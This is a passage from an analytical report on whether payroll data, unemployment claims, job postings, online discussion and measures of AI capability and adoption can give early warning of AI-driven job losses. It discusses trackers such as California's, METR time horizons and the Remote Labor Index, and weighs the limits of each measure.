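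The relative losses are almost equal, so a gap of this size is not enough to show that AI is the cause. An alarm based on it would also have gone off after both earlier recessions. However, employment of older workers in exposed industries fell in those periods but has recently been stable or rising. Because the recent decline is confined to young workers, it is at least less like an ordinary recession.

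The recent fall in R is also unusual for a period without a recession. Meng and Chen examined 30 overlapping three-year periods outside the 2007–2009 recession. In most of them, R changed by no more than 0.08 in either direction, but it recently fell by 0.18. This suggests that something unusual has happened to young workers in exposed industries, but Meng and Chen could not determine whether AI caused it.

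### What household surveys find

National surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed in ADP's data, but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large yearly Census Bureau survey. The two agree closely in professional services, information and finance, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows strong growth in exposed jobs. Changes to the survey's population weights explain some of the difference, but not enough to justify applying the 19% figure to the whole country.

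The CPS is too small to follow young workers in individual occupations, but researchers can pool exposed occupations. Meng and Chen found almost no change in the relative employment of young workers in exposed jobs through June 2025, then a gap of about 12% from July 2025 to September 2026. This result is fragile, because the gap shrank to 2% and was no longer statistically significant when they gave every combination of occupation and state equal weight.

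Anthropic used the CPS to measure hiring by counting how often people aged 22 to 25 reported a job they had not held the month before. Each month, about 2% started a job in an occupation with no observed exposure, and this rate stayed steady. From 2024, the rate for the most exposed occupations dropped by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, the rate for these occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, a difference that is barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no such drop.

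The result agrees with ADP's data on both the timing and the importance of hiring. But some of the missing recruits may have stayed in their old jobs, taken other work or returned to university, and surveys often misrecord job changes.

### When would the series have given a warning?

Nobody tracked this series in real time until recently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published their first results in August 2025, and the dashboard followed in June 2026. Richardson says in *Taking the guesswork out of AI prognostications* that it can detect changes before they appear in aggregate statistics. Past data allow a rough check of that claim.

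According to Richardson, employment of young workers in exposed jobs has been lower than a year earlier in every month since October 2023. With a three-week delay, the first negative reading would have come out in November 2023. A cautious observer who waited for six negative readings in a row would have raised the alarm in April 2024. The gap in Meng and Chen's CPS data began in July 2025, and the official figures for that month came out in August. On this comparison, the alarm would have come about 16 months before the official figures.

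This is probably too generous. The CPS sample was too small for Meng and Chen to reliably detect a gap below about 11% in the months to June 2025, so a smaller gap may have existed earlier. The six-month rule also benefits from hindsight, and the dashboard's figures for 2023 come from firms that were still ADP clients in 2026. Observers in 2023 would have had a different sample and a less accurate match between job titles and occupations.

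False alarms are a bigger problem. Early in the pandemic, employment of young workers in exposed occupations rose strongly relative to unexposed occupations, and the difference peaked in mid-2020. It then fell by about 13 percentage points before ChatGPT's release, or roughly 0.45 points a month, and by another 17 points afterwards, or roughly 0.4 points a month. The relative decline was about as fast before the release as after it, so an alarm based on its speed would have gone off before ChatGPT existed.

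Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the earlier fall only reversed the pandemic boom, while the later one left exposed jobs well below their 2018 and 2019 position. The distinction is reasonable, but an observer could not have drawn it until the gap had clearly passed the old level. If the gap widened evenly, it would have exceeded twice its 2026 standard error in spring 2024, about 18 months after November 2022. The signal could have come earlier if much of the decline happened by June 2023, as Iscenko and Curto Millet argue, but AI would then be a less likely cause.

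### Has wider unemployment followed?

More than two years after that hypothetical alarm, there is little sign of displacement. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a jump in unemployment among new graduates in June, July and August 2026. They found no significant increase compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but they found no increase on that measure either. They found some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations that allow remote work, which gives some support to Lambert and Schindler's explanation.

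Young people are also about as likely to have a job as they were in 2022. Meng and Chen report that 72.3% of 22- to 25-year-olds were employed in the first ten months of 2022, and 72.0% between July 2025 and September 2026. Many of those who would once have started in exposed occupations may be working in other occupations.

Young workers may also be earning less. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% for new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. ADP's data show little effect on pay because they compare wages within occupations. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now works in a shop is not counted as unemployed or included in the pay figures for programmers.

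## Do jobless claims, job postings and online text give an earlier signal?

Unemployment insurance covers most American employees, while ADP's payroll records cover only its clients. The weekly claims figures do not include claimants' occupations, but states also send the Department of Labor a monthly count of claimants in each of 22 broad occupation groups. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses these counts from January 2015 to October 2025 to check whether job losses in AI-exposed occupations began with ChatGPT's release.

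### Unemployment risk by occupation

For each occupation group, state and month, Frank and colleagues calculate an unemployment risk:

risk = 4U / (4U + E)

U is the number of people who claimed benefits in one week of the month, and E is the number employed, from the yearly OEWS. The formula multiplies U by 4 to scale one week up to a month, so if 1,000 people claim and 100,000 have jobs, the risk is 4,000/104,000, or 3.8%. Multiplying by 4 probably overstates the risk, because many people claim for weeks in a row and the formula counts them more than once. This affects comparisons between occupations much less, because it inflates every figure by nearly the same factor.

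The table shows the average risk in five of the groups, with exposure based on the Eloundou scores.

| Occupation group | Exposure | 2015–19 | 2022 | 2023–25 | Change since 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.74 | 3.8% | 2.4% | 4.6% | +87% |
| Office and administrative support | 0.60 | 3.3% | 2.6% | 3.2% | +22% |
| Business and finance | 0.52 | 3.1% | 1.9% | 2.7% | +39% |
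| Healthcare practitioners | 0.34 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% | +8% |
| Construction | 0.07 | 11.8% | 8.4% | 8.8% | +5% |

In these averages, risk rose most in the most exposed group, but the timing does not fit displacement by AI. In the most exposed occupations, risk reached a low in early 2022 and began rising months before ChatGPT's release that November. It then levelled off, just as more people started using AI. Exposed occupations normally have a risk 20% to 80% lower than unexposed ones. That gap shrank from early 2022 and had disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. The pattern is similar with exposure scores based on Claude use.

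Frank and colleagues also ran an algorithm that searches for dates when the level of risk shifted. It found breaks in April 2020, April 2021 and April 2022 at every level of exposure. The three most exposed fifths of occupations had another break between April and June 2023, after which risk flattened or fell. These dates are weaker evidence than the early rise in the series itself, because the algorithm required at least 12 months between breaks. With a break in April 2022, it could not place another until April 2023, and so could not have found one at ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

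### A false alarm from interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, about when risk in exposed occupations started to rise. To separate the two explanations, Frank and colleagues fitted a series of models that in simplified form look like this:

log₁₀(risk) = a + bX + c(X × R) + d(X × G) + other terms

X is an occupation's exposure, from 0 to 1. R is the Federal Reserve's policy rate in percentage points, and G is 1 from December 2022 onwards and 0 before. The coefficient c measures how the exposure gap changes with the policy rate, and d measures how the gap changed after ChatGPT's release.

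Without the term with c, the estimate of d was 0.261 and highly significant, which would mean that risk in fully exposed occupations had risen by 82% relative to unexposed ones (10^0.261 ≈ 1.82). When the term was included, d fell to −0.110 and was no longer significant. In that model, the terms for AI exposure after ChatGPT's release explained less than 0.1% of the variation in risk. In a simpler model with interest rates alone, risk in fully exposed occupations is 66% lower than in unexposed ones when the rate is zero, but only 19% lower when the rate is 5%.

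Suppose a government agency had set up a live tracker in 2023 that measured changes from ChatGPT's release and did not control for interest rates. It could have reported a large, statistically significant deterioration in jobs exposed to AI and attributed it to ChatGPT, which would probably have been a false alarm. Data going back to early 2022 would have raised doubts, because the deterioration began before ChatGPT's release. A comparison with the years before the pandemic would not have been enough to raise them, because risk in computing rose from about a third of that in construction in 2015–19 to about half in 2023–25.

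The interest-rate test does not prove that interest rates were the cause, and Frank and colleagues do not claim that it does. The policy rate exceeded 3% in only two months before ChatGPT's release, so the model has almost no data on high rates before then. The researchers mention other possible causes that also predate the release, including the end of the pandemic hiring boom and a 2022 tax change that made firms spread the deduction for software developers' salaries over five years. In a few states, including California and Washington, risk in computing rose after the release, so the timing there does not rule out AI.

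The same overlap could also hide real displacement, because a tracker that controls for interest rates might attribute job losses caused by AI to high rates. If high rates rather than AI removed exposed occupations' old advantage, those occupations should regain it once rates fall. A live tracker could check this, although other changes in the economy would complicate the comparison.

### California's tracker

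The national claims data are of little use for California, the centre of the American technology industry. In 20 of the 22 occupation groups, the state reported no claimants in more than half the months from January 2020 to October 2025, mostly because of problems in how it matches its occupation codes to the national ones. Frank and colleagues excluded the missing figures and found the same timing when they dropped the whole state.

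California now has its own tracker, built by the state's Employment Development Department and the California Policy Lab, a research centre at the University of California. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. People who apply for benefits choose their last occupation from a list. The tracker gives each occupation one score for potential exposure to AI, from Eloundou and colleagues, and another for observed exposure, based on Claude use. It then counts the new claims from occupations in the top quarter of scores.

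Broad occupation codes make the count less precise. One code covers bookkeepers, bank tellers, stock clerks and sports umpires. Its average potential exposure is 0.53, so the tracker classes everyone in it as highly exposed. Bookkeepers score 0.80, but stock clerks score only 0.18. A warehouse that laid off its stock clerks could therefore raise the count of AI-exposed claims.

Hyman and colleagues found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations through May 2026. These occupations made up 30.3% of claims in 2023–25, up from 27.8% in 2017–19. But among people with a bachelor's degree, claims from highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed occupations also rose by more than half in the San Francisco Bay Area, though the average exposure of claimants there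 began rising several months before ChatGPT's release, as risk did in the national data. The researchers doubt that the aftermath of the pandemic explains why claims stayed high into 2026, but they do not attribute the increase to AI.

One test of the tracker used six large employers that had announced mass layoffs and blamed AI. Claims from these firms' workers were steady at around 100 a week, then jumped in the week of the layoffs. About 58% of the affected workers filed within ten weeks. The test shows that claims data pick up mass layoffs quickly, but not that the tracker can identify the cause, because a technology company that cut the same jobs for another reason would produce the same jump.

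California Policy Lab has since published monthly updates in its *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026). The table shows the month-to-month change in the three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations.

| Month (2026) | Potential exposure | Observed exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July | +1.0% | +3.1% |
| August | −1.2% | −1.0% |
| September | −4.4% | −9.1% |
| October, seasonally adjusted | −1.3% | −2.0% |

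None of these readings suggests a wave of displacement, and the lab describes every monthly change as within the normal range. Seasonal adjustment changed the direction of the September reading. The raw averages in the table fell, but adjusted claims rose slightly.

The tracker has little advantage in speed. Its October figures came out on 12 November, while the national jobs report usually comes out early in the month. The three-month average adds further delay. If claims jumped by 10% and stayed there, the average would rise by only 3.3% in the first month, less than September's ordinary seasonal movement. The tracker does add detail by occupation, education and region. The California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Introducing The Nation's First AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026) presents it as a way to decide where to offer retraining and help with job searches. Hyman told Route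 Fifty (*California has started to track AI-related job loss*, 2026) that the findings are an early signal and do not call for any particular policy.

### Displacement without layoffs

Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate rise in jobless claims from young workers in exposed occupations. This is compatible with the hiring slowdown in ADP's payroll records, because people who are never hired usually cannot claim benefits.

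A computer simulation shows how far unemployment and layoffs could diverge. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, models a labour market with 300 people and 25 firms, in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside humans. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant. They dismiss a human if an adequate AI is available and the saving over 12 periods exceeds the cost of firing:

12 × (w − c) > F

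Here w is the human wage, c is the cost of the AI and F is the firing cost, which is 2 in the main version. If the wage is 1 and the AI costs 0.7, the saving is 3.6, so the firm replaces the worker. If the AI costs 0.9, the saving is only 1.2, so the firm keeps the worker.

| Cost of AI relative to the human wage | Rise in unemployment (percentage points) | Dismissals per run | Jobs at all firms, human and AI |
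| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 4.1 | 22 | 312 |
| 80% | 7.0 | 22 | 297 |
| 90% | 7.5 | 0 | 290 |
| 100% | 9.2 | 0 | 277 |

Unemployment rises most when AI costs as much as a human, even though firms don't dismiss anyone to make room for it. Cheap AI leads firms to expand, which also creates openings for people. Firms have less reason to expand when AI is that expensive, but AI systems still fill many of the openings because they apply to five firms per period, while a person applies to about one. Unemployment still rises by 8.5 points even if AI systems apply to only one firm per period.

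This is a simulation with invented parameters, and Fofanah says its numbers do not describe any real market. In the model, wages cannot fall and the supply of AI applicants is practically unlimited. A real firm would also have little reason to adopt AI that saves no money. The mechanism is still useful, because people leave jobs all the time and displacement can occur when AI fills the vacancies.

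California's tracker counts new claims, so it would stay flat if hiring slowed but layoffs didn't rise. Frank's measure counts everyone receiving benefits in a given week, so it would rise if people took longer to find work. For example, if 1,000 people start claiming each week and stay on benefits for 15 weeks, there are 15,000 claimants at any time. If slower hiring keeps them on benefits for 20 weeks, the number rises to 20,000 with no extra layoffs. The signal would fade as people used up their benefits, which last up to 26 weeks in California.

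Online career profiles can show hiring directly, but recent changes in them can be misleading. Frank and colleagues used profiles collected by Revelio Labs to measure how long graduates took to find their first job. Graduates of 2023 and 2024 who entered fully exposed occupations seemed to take about half a month longer than classmates who entered unexposed ones, whereas in earlier years those entering exposed occupations had been faster. But the data ended in December 2024, so the researchers had followed recent graduates for less time. When they counted only jobs that started within a year of graduation, the class of 2023 showed no such reversal. A live tracker could easily produce the same false signal because it always has less data on the newest group.

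### Job postings

Job advertisements should respond to a change in hiring before employment does. The job site Indeed publishes a seasonally adjusted index of American job postings relative to their level on 1 February 2020. It updates the index weekly, well ahead of JOLTS.

Postings weakened in exposed occupations, but again too early for AI to be the obvious cause. Indeed's postings for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply. Frank and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis in which New York Fed researchers used advertisements collected by the data company Lightcast. The researchers found that postings for exposed occupations had started to decline relative to others before ChatGPT's release. Within highly exposed occupations, postings for junior and senior roles fell at similar rates, which does not fit the idea that AI replaces beginners first. Frank and colleagues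 also cite a March 2026 Federal Reserve Board study that found no reduction in hiring where firms use AI most.

Postings can also fall without any loss of jobs. Suppose 200 of a firm's 1,000 employees leave in a normal year, and the firm posts 200 vacancies to replace them. If workers become more cautious about quitting and only 150 leave, the firm needs 150 postings to stay the same size, so postings fall by 25% with no change in employment. The number of live postings would also fall if firms filled vacancies faster, because each posting would stay online for less time.

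A fall in postings is therefore a reason to check quits and hires before concluding that firms want fewer workers. In the example, hires also fall, but only because fewer people quit. If firms were not replacing everyone who left, hires would fall further than departures and employment would shrink.

### Online discussion

People may talk about new AI tools before their employers reorganise work around them. Cao, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?*, measured how often news articles and Reddit posts described uses of language models in each of 13 occupation groups. They compared this with Indeed's index and with hiring, job tenure and time out of work in about four million LinkedIn profiles. They report that discussion predicted changes one to seven months ahead.

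Their main method is a Granger test, which checks whether one series helps to predict another beyond what the second series' own past reveals:

Yₜ = a + Σ bᵢYₜ₋ᵢ + Σ cᵢXₜ₋ᵢ + error

Y is a labour-market measure such as job postings, X is the amount of discussion, and i is the lag in months. If the coefficients cᵢ are jointly different from zero, past discussion helps to predict Y. Discussion led postings by one month in healthcare and five months in computing. For education, the paper gives a lead of about seven months in one passage and one month in another.

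The number of tests is a serious weakness. With 13 occupation groups, four outcomes, two sources and seven possible lags, there are 728 possible tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 36 would look significant by chance even if discussion predicted nothing, and Cao and colleagues report no correction for this. The data also cover only June 2022 to June 2024, so a test with seven lags estimates 15 coefficients from at most 25 months.

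Cao and colleagues tested their forecasts on months not used to fit the model. They fitted it to ten months of data, predicted one or three months ahead, then moved the window forward. Reddit discussion improved one-month forecasts of postings in several occupation groups. But every forecast fell within the same two years, which contained one surge of interest in AI and one long decline in postings, so any series that rose after ChatGPT's release might have seemed useful.

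A stricter test would fix the occupations, sources and lags chosen from this period and use them to predict what happened after June 2024. The lead would probably shrink a lot and might disappear in many occupations. Google Flu Trends lost its accuracy in the same way when conditions changed. The meaning of online discussion has probably changed too, since a post about using a chatbot at work was news in 2022 and is ordinary now. Even if the lead survived, the Granger test does not show whether more discussion means fewer jobs or more, and a warning system would need that information.

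### Language models as forecasters

Language models could in principle combine these sources, because they can read news and interpret numbers. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (Osborn, Valecha and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on Indeed's index for 55 sectors. The models received data for 2020 to 2023 and predicted 2024 and 2025. The paper compared them with a moving average, which predicts that the next value will equal the mean of the last three.

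On quarterly data, the moving average beat every model. Its mean squared error was 526, compared with 1,206 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Taking square roots, the typical errors were about 23 and 35 index points. On yearly data, GPT-4o-mini did better, with a mean squared error of 656 against 1,525 for the moving average. But the moving average was easy to beat on yearly data because the three years of data reached back to the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022.

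When the researchers asked for forecasts as growth rates instead of values, some answers were so extreme that the average squared error exceeded 10²⁹. An automatic warning system would need to reject such answers before they triggered an alarm.

These results are weak evidence about current models, because GPT-4o-mini and the two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 that Osborn and colleagues tested are more than two years old. The models also received only past index values and a short instruction, sometimes with a role such as "HR Manager", so the test did not measure whether they could find early signs of displacement in news or company reports.

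Repeating the test with a newer model would not be enough, because its training data may already contain the outcomes for 2024 and 2025. Osborn and colleagues suspect this problem in another part of their benchmark, where errors were lower for years that overlapped with the models' training data. Researchers could run a fair test by publishing current models' forecasts for 2027 now and comparing them with a moving average as the data arrive.

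## Can measures of AI capability, adoption and use warn before jobs are affected?

Payrolls, unemployment claims and job postings move only after employers have changed their plans. Measures of AI capability and use could move sooner, because both increase before AI displaces workers. Capability tests should move first, then adoption surveys, then records of how people use AI and what they pay for it.

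### Time horizons

The best-known measure of capability comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

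p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon, and b determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. With an illustrative b of 1 and a horizon of 27 hours, the model would complete 80% of tasks that take a person 6.75 hours and 96% of those that take one hour.

The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. At the current pace, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year and reach a working month of 167 hours in nine or ten months.

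The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every recalculation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such errors are plausible for long tasks because, in the January 2026 version of its test, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

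*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how much a single estimate can change a forecaster's view. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier, and Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for the new estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range equivalent to 13 months of progress at the current pace. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to the original forecast, although the tasks have changed.

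Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always make tasks harder by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may have exaggerated progress while models' horizons were below 30 minutes, but it can't explain the rapid growth since March 2025, when horizons were already longer than that.

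### Tests of paid work

METR gives three reasons why a long time horizon does not mean that AI can do a job. Its task times for humans are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who already knows the project. The tasks come from a few technical fields. They also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and results that are harder to judge.

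Models have improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, because developers can train them by rewarding correct answers. METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement, such as designing new evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If this pattern lasts, jobs whose output is easy to check, such as some kinds of programming, will probably change first, so a warning system should monitor them most closely.

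Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* tests AI on 240 complete paid projects from the freelance market, including design, architecture, video and data analysis. Together they represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. Human judges compare the AI's result with the one a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to about 16% in July 2026. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, put the July figure at 16.1%, while the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Part of the rise may come from a better test set-up, since the newer models had stronger supporting software and a second AI that criticised drafts. With 240 projects, the 15.8% score has a margin of sampling error of nearly five percentage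 points.

A score like this may not affect jobs yet because AI could still be the more expensive option. The average project was worth about $583, and the test capped Fable 5's costs at $150 per project. If every attempt cost $150 and 15.8% succeeded, a client would spend about $950 for each acceptable result, plus the cost of checking the work. AI would become cheaper once the success rate passed 26%, or about 13% if the cost of an attempt halved. This estimate is probably too high, because many attempts cost less than the limit and clients would try the most suitable projects first.

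Demand for human work could therefore change abruptly after a gradual rise in AI capability, and the timing depends on AI's price as well as its test scores. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than it did for any earlier transformative technology (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

Tests of real work are expensive to repeat because people have to judge the results. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models. It estimated a success rate of 17.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whereas human judges had found 6.25%. One reason was that the AI judge could not operate professional software well enough to spot fakes, such as an attractive picture that did not match the 3D model behind it. A monthly tracker that relied on such a judge could have shown a nearly threefold jump in automation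 that had not happened. The judge ranked the models almost correctly, so it could help decide which ones people should test.

The Center for AI Safety also found that models' success on the index did not fall as projects took people longer. Models took minutes to finish some projects that would take a person hours, but failed at some that people can do quickly, such as transcribing music. A longer time horizon on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to which other kinds of work AI will take over next.

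Epoch AI tried to automate its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% on average in October, so a person would still need to find and finish about a third of the work. Newer models were available in November, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

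Performance inside AI companies may be weaker than the tests suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data OpenAI and Google have published about their own work. For the same models, the estimated length of task completed 80% of the time was 33 times as long as in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's. Naam inferred the estimates from a broader index of capability, so the gap partly reflects that conversion. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone to complete. But an error far smaller than a factor of 33 would still ruin an attempt to predict from test scores when office work will be automated.

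An average success rate can also hide tasks that AI does reliably. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR found that it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that could identify the reliable third could automate those tasks without waiting for the average to improve.

### Why adoption surveys disagree

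Surveys show whether firms and workers have started using AI, but their estimates differ widely. In a recent international survey of executives, 78% of firms used AI. In a World Bank survey from 2025–26, 42.7% of American firms and 23.4% of formal firms in India did (both summarised in Orrell 2026, *THE DAILY SCRAPE*).

The two surveys sampled different countries and firms, but surveys of a single economy could also disagree this much. Suppose an economy has 90 firms with 10 workers each and 10 firms with 400 workers each. Of these, 27 of the small firms and nine of the large ones use AI. In the firms that use AI, 40% of workers use it, for 15% of their hours.

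| Question | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| What share of firms use AI? | 36% |
| What share of people work at a firm that uses AI? | 79% |
| What share of people use AI at work? | 32% |
| What share of working hours do people spend using AI? | 4.7% |

All four answers are correct. Business surveys often count every firm equally and so mostly describe small firms, while those that weight firms by employment mostly describe large ones. Surveys of workers, such as Gallup's, can include people who use a chatbot without telling their employer, while a manager answering a business survey may say yes because the firm has a licence that few staff use. Payment records, such as those of the corporate card company Ramp, don't depend on what people remember or know, but they cover only that company's customers and miss free tools.

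Measured adoption also depends on how a survey defines AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's list of surveys includes one of firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia that covers robotics and autonomous vehicles as well as text generation. Another survey on the list reported in 2025 that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT. That figure includes people who tried it once at home, but not programmers who use only Claude.

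Changing a survey question about AI use can produce an increase that looks like a burst of automation. If a survey first asks whether a firm uses AI to produce its goods or services, and later asks whether it uses AI in any business function, a bakery that uses a chatbot only for its advertisements will change its answer from no to yes. Statisticians could measure how much of the increase came from the new wording by still asking half the sample the old question for a few months.

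AI adoption has generally risen, although the Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that some recent surveys show use at work falling. AI capability was improving rapidly at the time, so adoption and capability measures can move in opposite directions. Yes-or-no measures of AI use also become less useful as adoption spreads. Once 78% of firms use AI, the share can rise by only 22 more percentage points, even if those firms go from drafting emails with AI to automating whole departments.

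### Hours of use and time saved

Frequency of use has more room to grow, and Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. The number of hours people use AI is even more informative. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks Americans how much they use generative AI, which produces text, images or code. According to Meng and Chen, employed adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their work hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours.

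In a 40-hour week, workers would use AI for 1.6 to 2.5 hours and save 34 to 53 minutes, or about 21 minutes for each hour of use. These are workers' own estimates, and people may find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without AI.

Saved time does not necessarily reduce an employer's need for labour. Someone who finishes a report early may check it more carefully, start another task or take a longer break. Executives in the survey that Orrell summarises thought AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the previous three years, or about 0.6% in total. That is less than half of the time savings American workers report. The two surveys cover different people, but one explanation for the gap is that much of the saved time has not yet led to extra output. Firms could later use those savings to cut jobs even if AI did not improve further, so low displacement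 today is only weak evidence about displacement next year.

The survey is also limited by its focus on people. If a firm replaces a clerk's data entry with software that runs overnight, no worker reports using AI for those hours. The clerk's own hours of AI use might fall to zero if the clerk loses the job. Reported hours of AI use could therefore level off just as automation accelerates.

Hours of use also match the exposure indices poorly. Meng and Chen compared Anthropic's observed exposure with reported AI hours in 22 broad occupation groups. They estimated a slope of 0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.56), where a slope of 1 would mean that hours rose in proportion to exposure. A tracker could flag quite different occupations depending on which measure it used, though 22 groups are too few to show which measure is wrong.

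### Automation and augmentation

How people use AI may matter more than how much they use it. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts Claude's usage in each occupation into automation, where people hand over a whole task, and augmentation, where they work on it with the AI. For example, asking Claude for a finished sales summary counts as automation, while writing the summary oneself and asking for comments on each draft counts as augmentation.

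As in the ADP study, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard shows weaker employment among young workers in occupations where more of the Claude use is automated, but no clear relation between their employment and the augmented share. If all use were either automation or augmentation, a higher share of one would mean a lower share of the other, and any relation between employment and one share would appear in reverse for the other. Some use must therefore belong to neither category, and it must be large enough and vary enough between occupations to explain the difference. How Anthropic classifies ambiguous conversations could affect the result.

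Timing is a bigger problem for early warning. The lab's launch report compared usage shares from an Anthropic report published in March 2026 with changes in employment since 2022, so the usage data came after most of the changes they are supposed to explain. Causation could also run the other way. A firm that struggles to hire junior staff, or has stopped hiring them to save money, may then give their work to Claude. The lab describes the result as a correlation, not a causal link.

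The automated share can also fall while substitution grows. Suppose people in an occupation use Claude for 100 tasks a week and automate 40 of them. A year later, they use it for 300 tasks a week and automate 90. The automated share drops from 40% to 30%, although the number of automated tasks more than doubles. Changes in who uses Claude can also distort the share, as they distorted the exposure rankings. A tracker should therefore measure the volume of automated use as well as its share, and compare the same group of customers over time.

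### Revenue as a measure of paid use

Customers' payments to AI developers are harder to misreport than survey answers, and they exclude casual use of free products. Developers that sell shares to the public have to publish audited accounts, and Newsroom America reports that Anthropic recently had a large stock market flotation. But quarterly accounts come out weeks after the quarter ends, and they do not break down revenue by the occupation of the people whose work the AI does.

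Revenue is price multiplied by quantity sold, so it can greatly understate growth in use when prices fall. If the price per task drops by 90% and customers buy 15 times as many tasks, revenue rises by only 50%. A price war could make revenue fall during a surge in automation. A better indicator would adjust revenue for price and quality, much as statisticians do when they measure output.

We also can't tell from spending on AI whether it is replacing workers. American firms in part of the executive survey expect to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI in 2026. For a firm whose average employee costs $100,000 a year, that is 2% of labour costs, about the same as the share of hours that workers say AI saves them. The firm might recover the money by employing fewer people, or it might be paying for better work from the same staff. Some of the largest buyers are also unusual. Stewart describes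 OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring, but an AI developer's experiments are a poor guide to what an insurance company will do.

Freelance marketplaces show how much clients spend on particular kinds of work. Clients can stop hiring freelancers without dismissing anyone, so demand there could fall before payrolls do. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, finds that demand is shifting between services as AI use grows, and that projects involving AI have larger budgets and more hours. But a client who uses ChatGPT to design a logo may never post the job, so project budgets can miss lost work. The total number of postings for logo design, compared with postings for services that AI cannot yet provide, would be a better warning of displacement.

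### Have any of these series predicted a change in employment?

So far, no measure of AI capability, adoption or use has a record of giving warning before jobs are affected. The longest time horizon grew about 27-fold between March 2025 and November 2026, but executives in the international survey reported almost no net effect on employment over the previous three years. More than 40% of firms expected AI to change their employment, some expecting gains and others losses.

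Young workers' employment did not closely track AI capability either. Their exposure gap in ADP's data widened more slowly than average in the year to July 2026, while progress on METR's tests accelerated. Firms may need several years to reorganise, in which case the effects of today's models are still to come. But if the delay could be anywhere from one to ten years, almost any later fall in employment would seem to confirm the warning.

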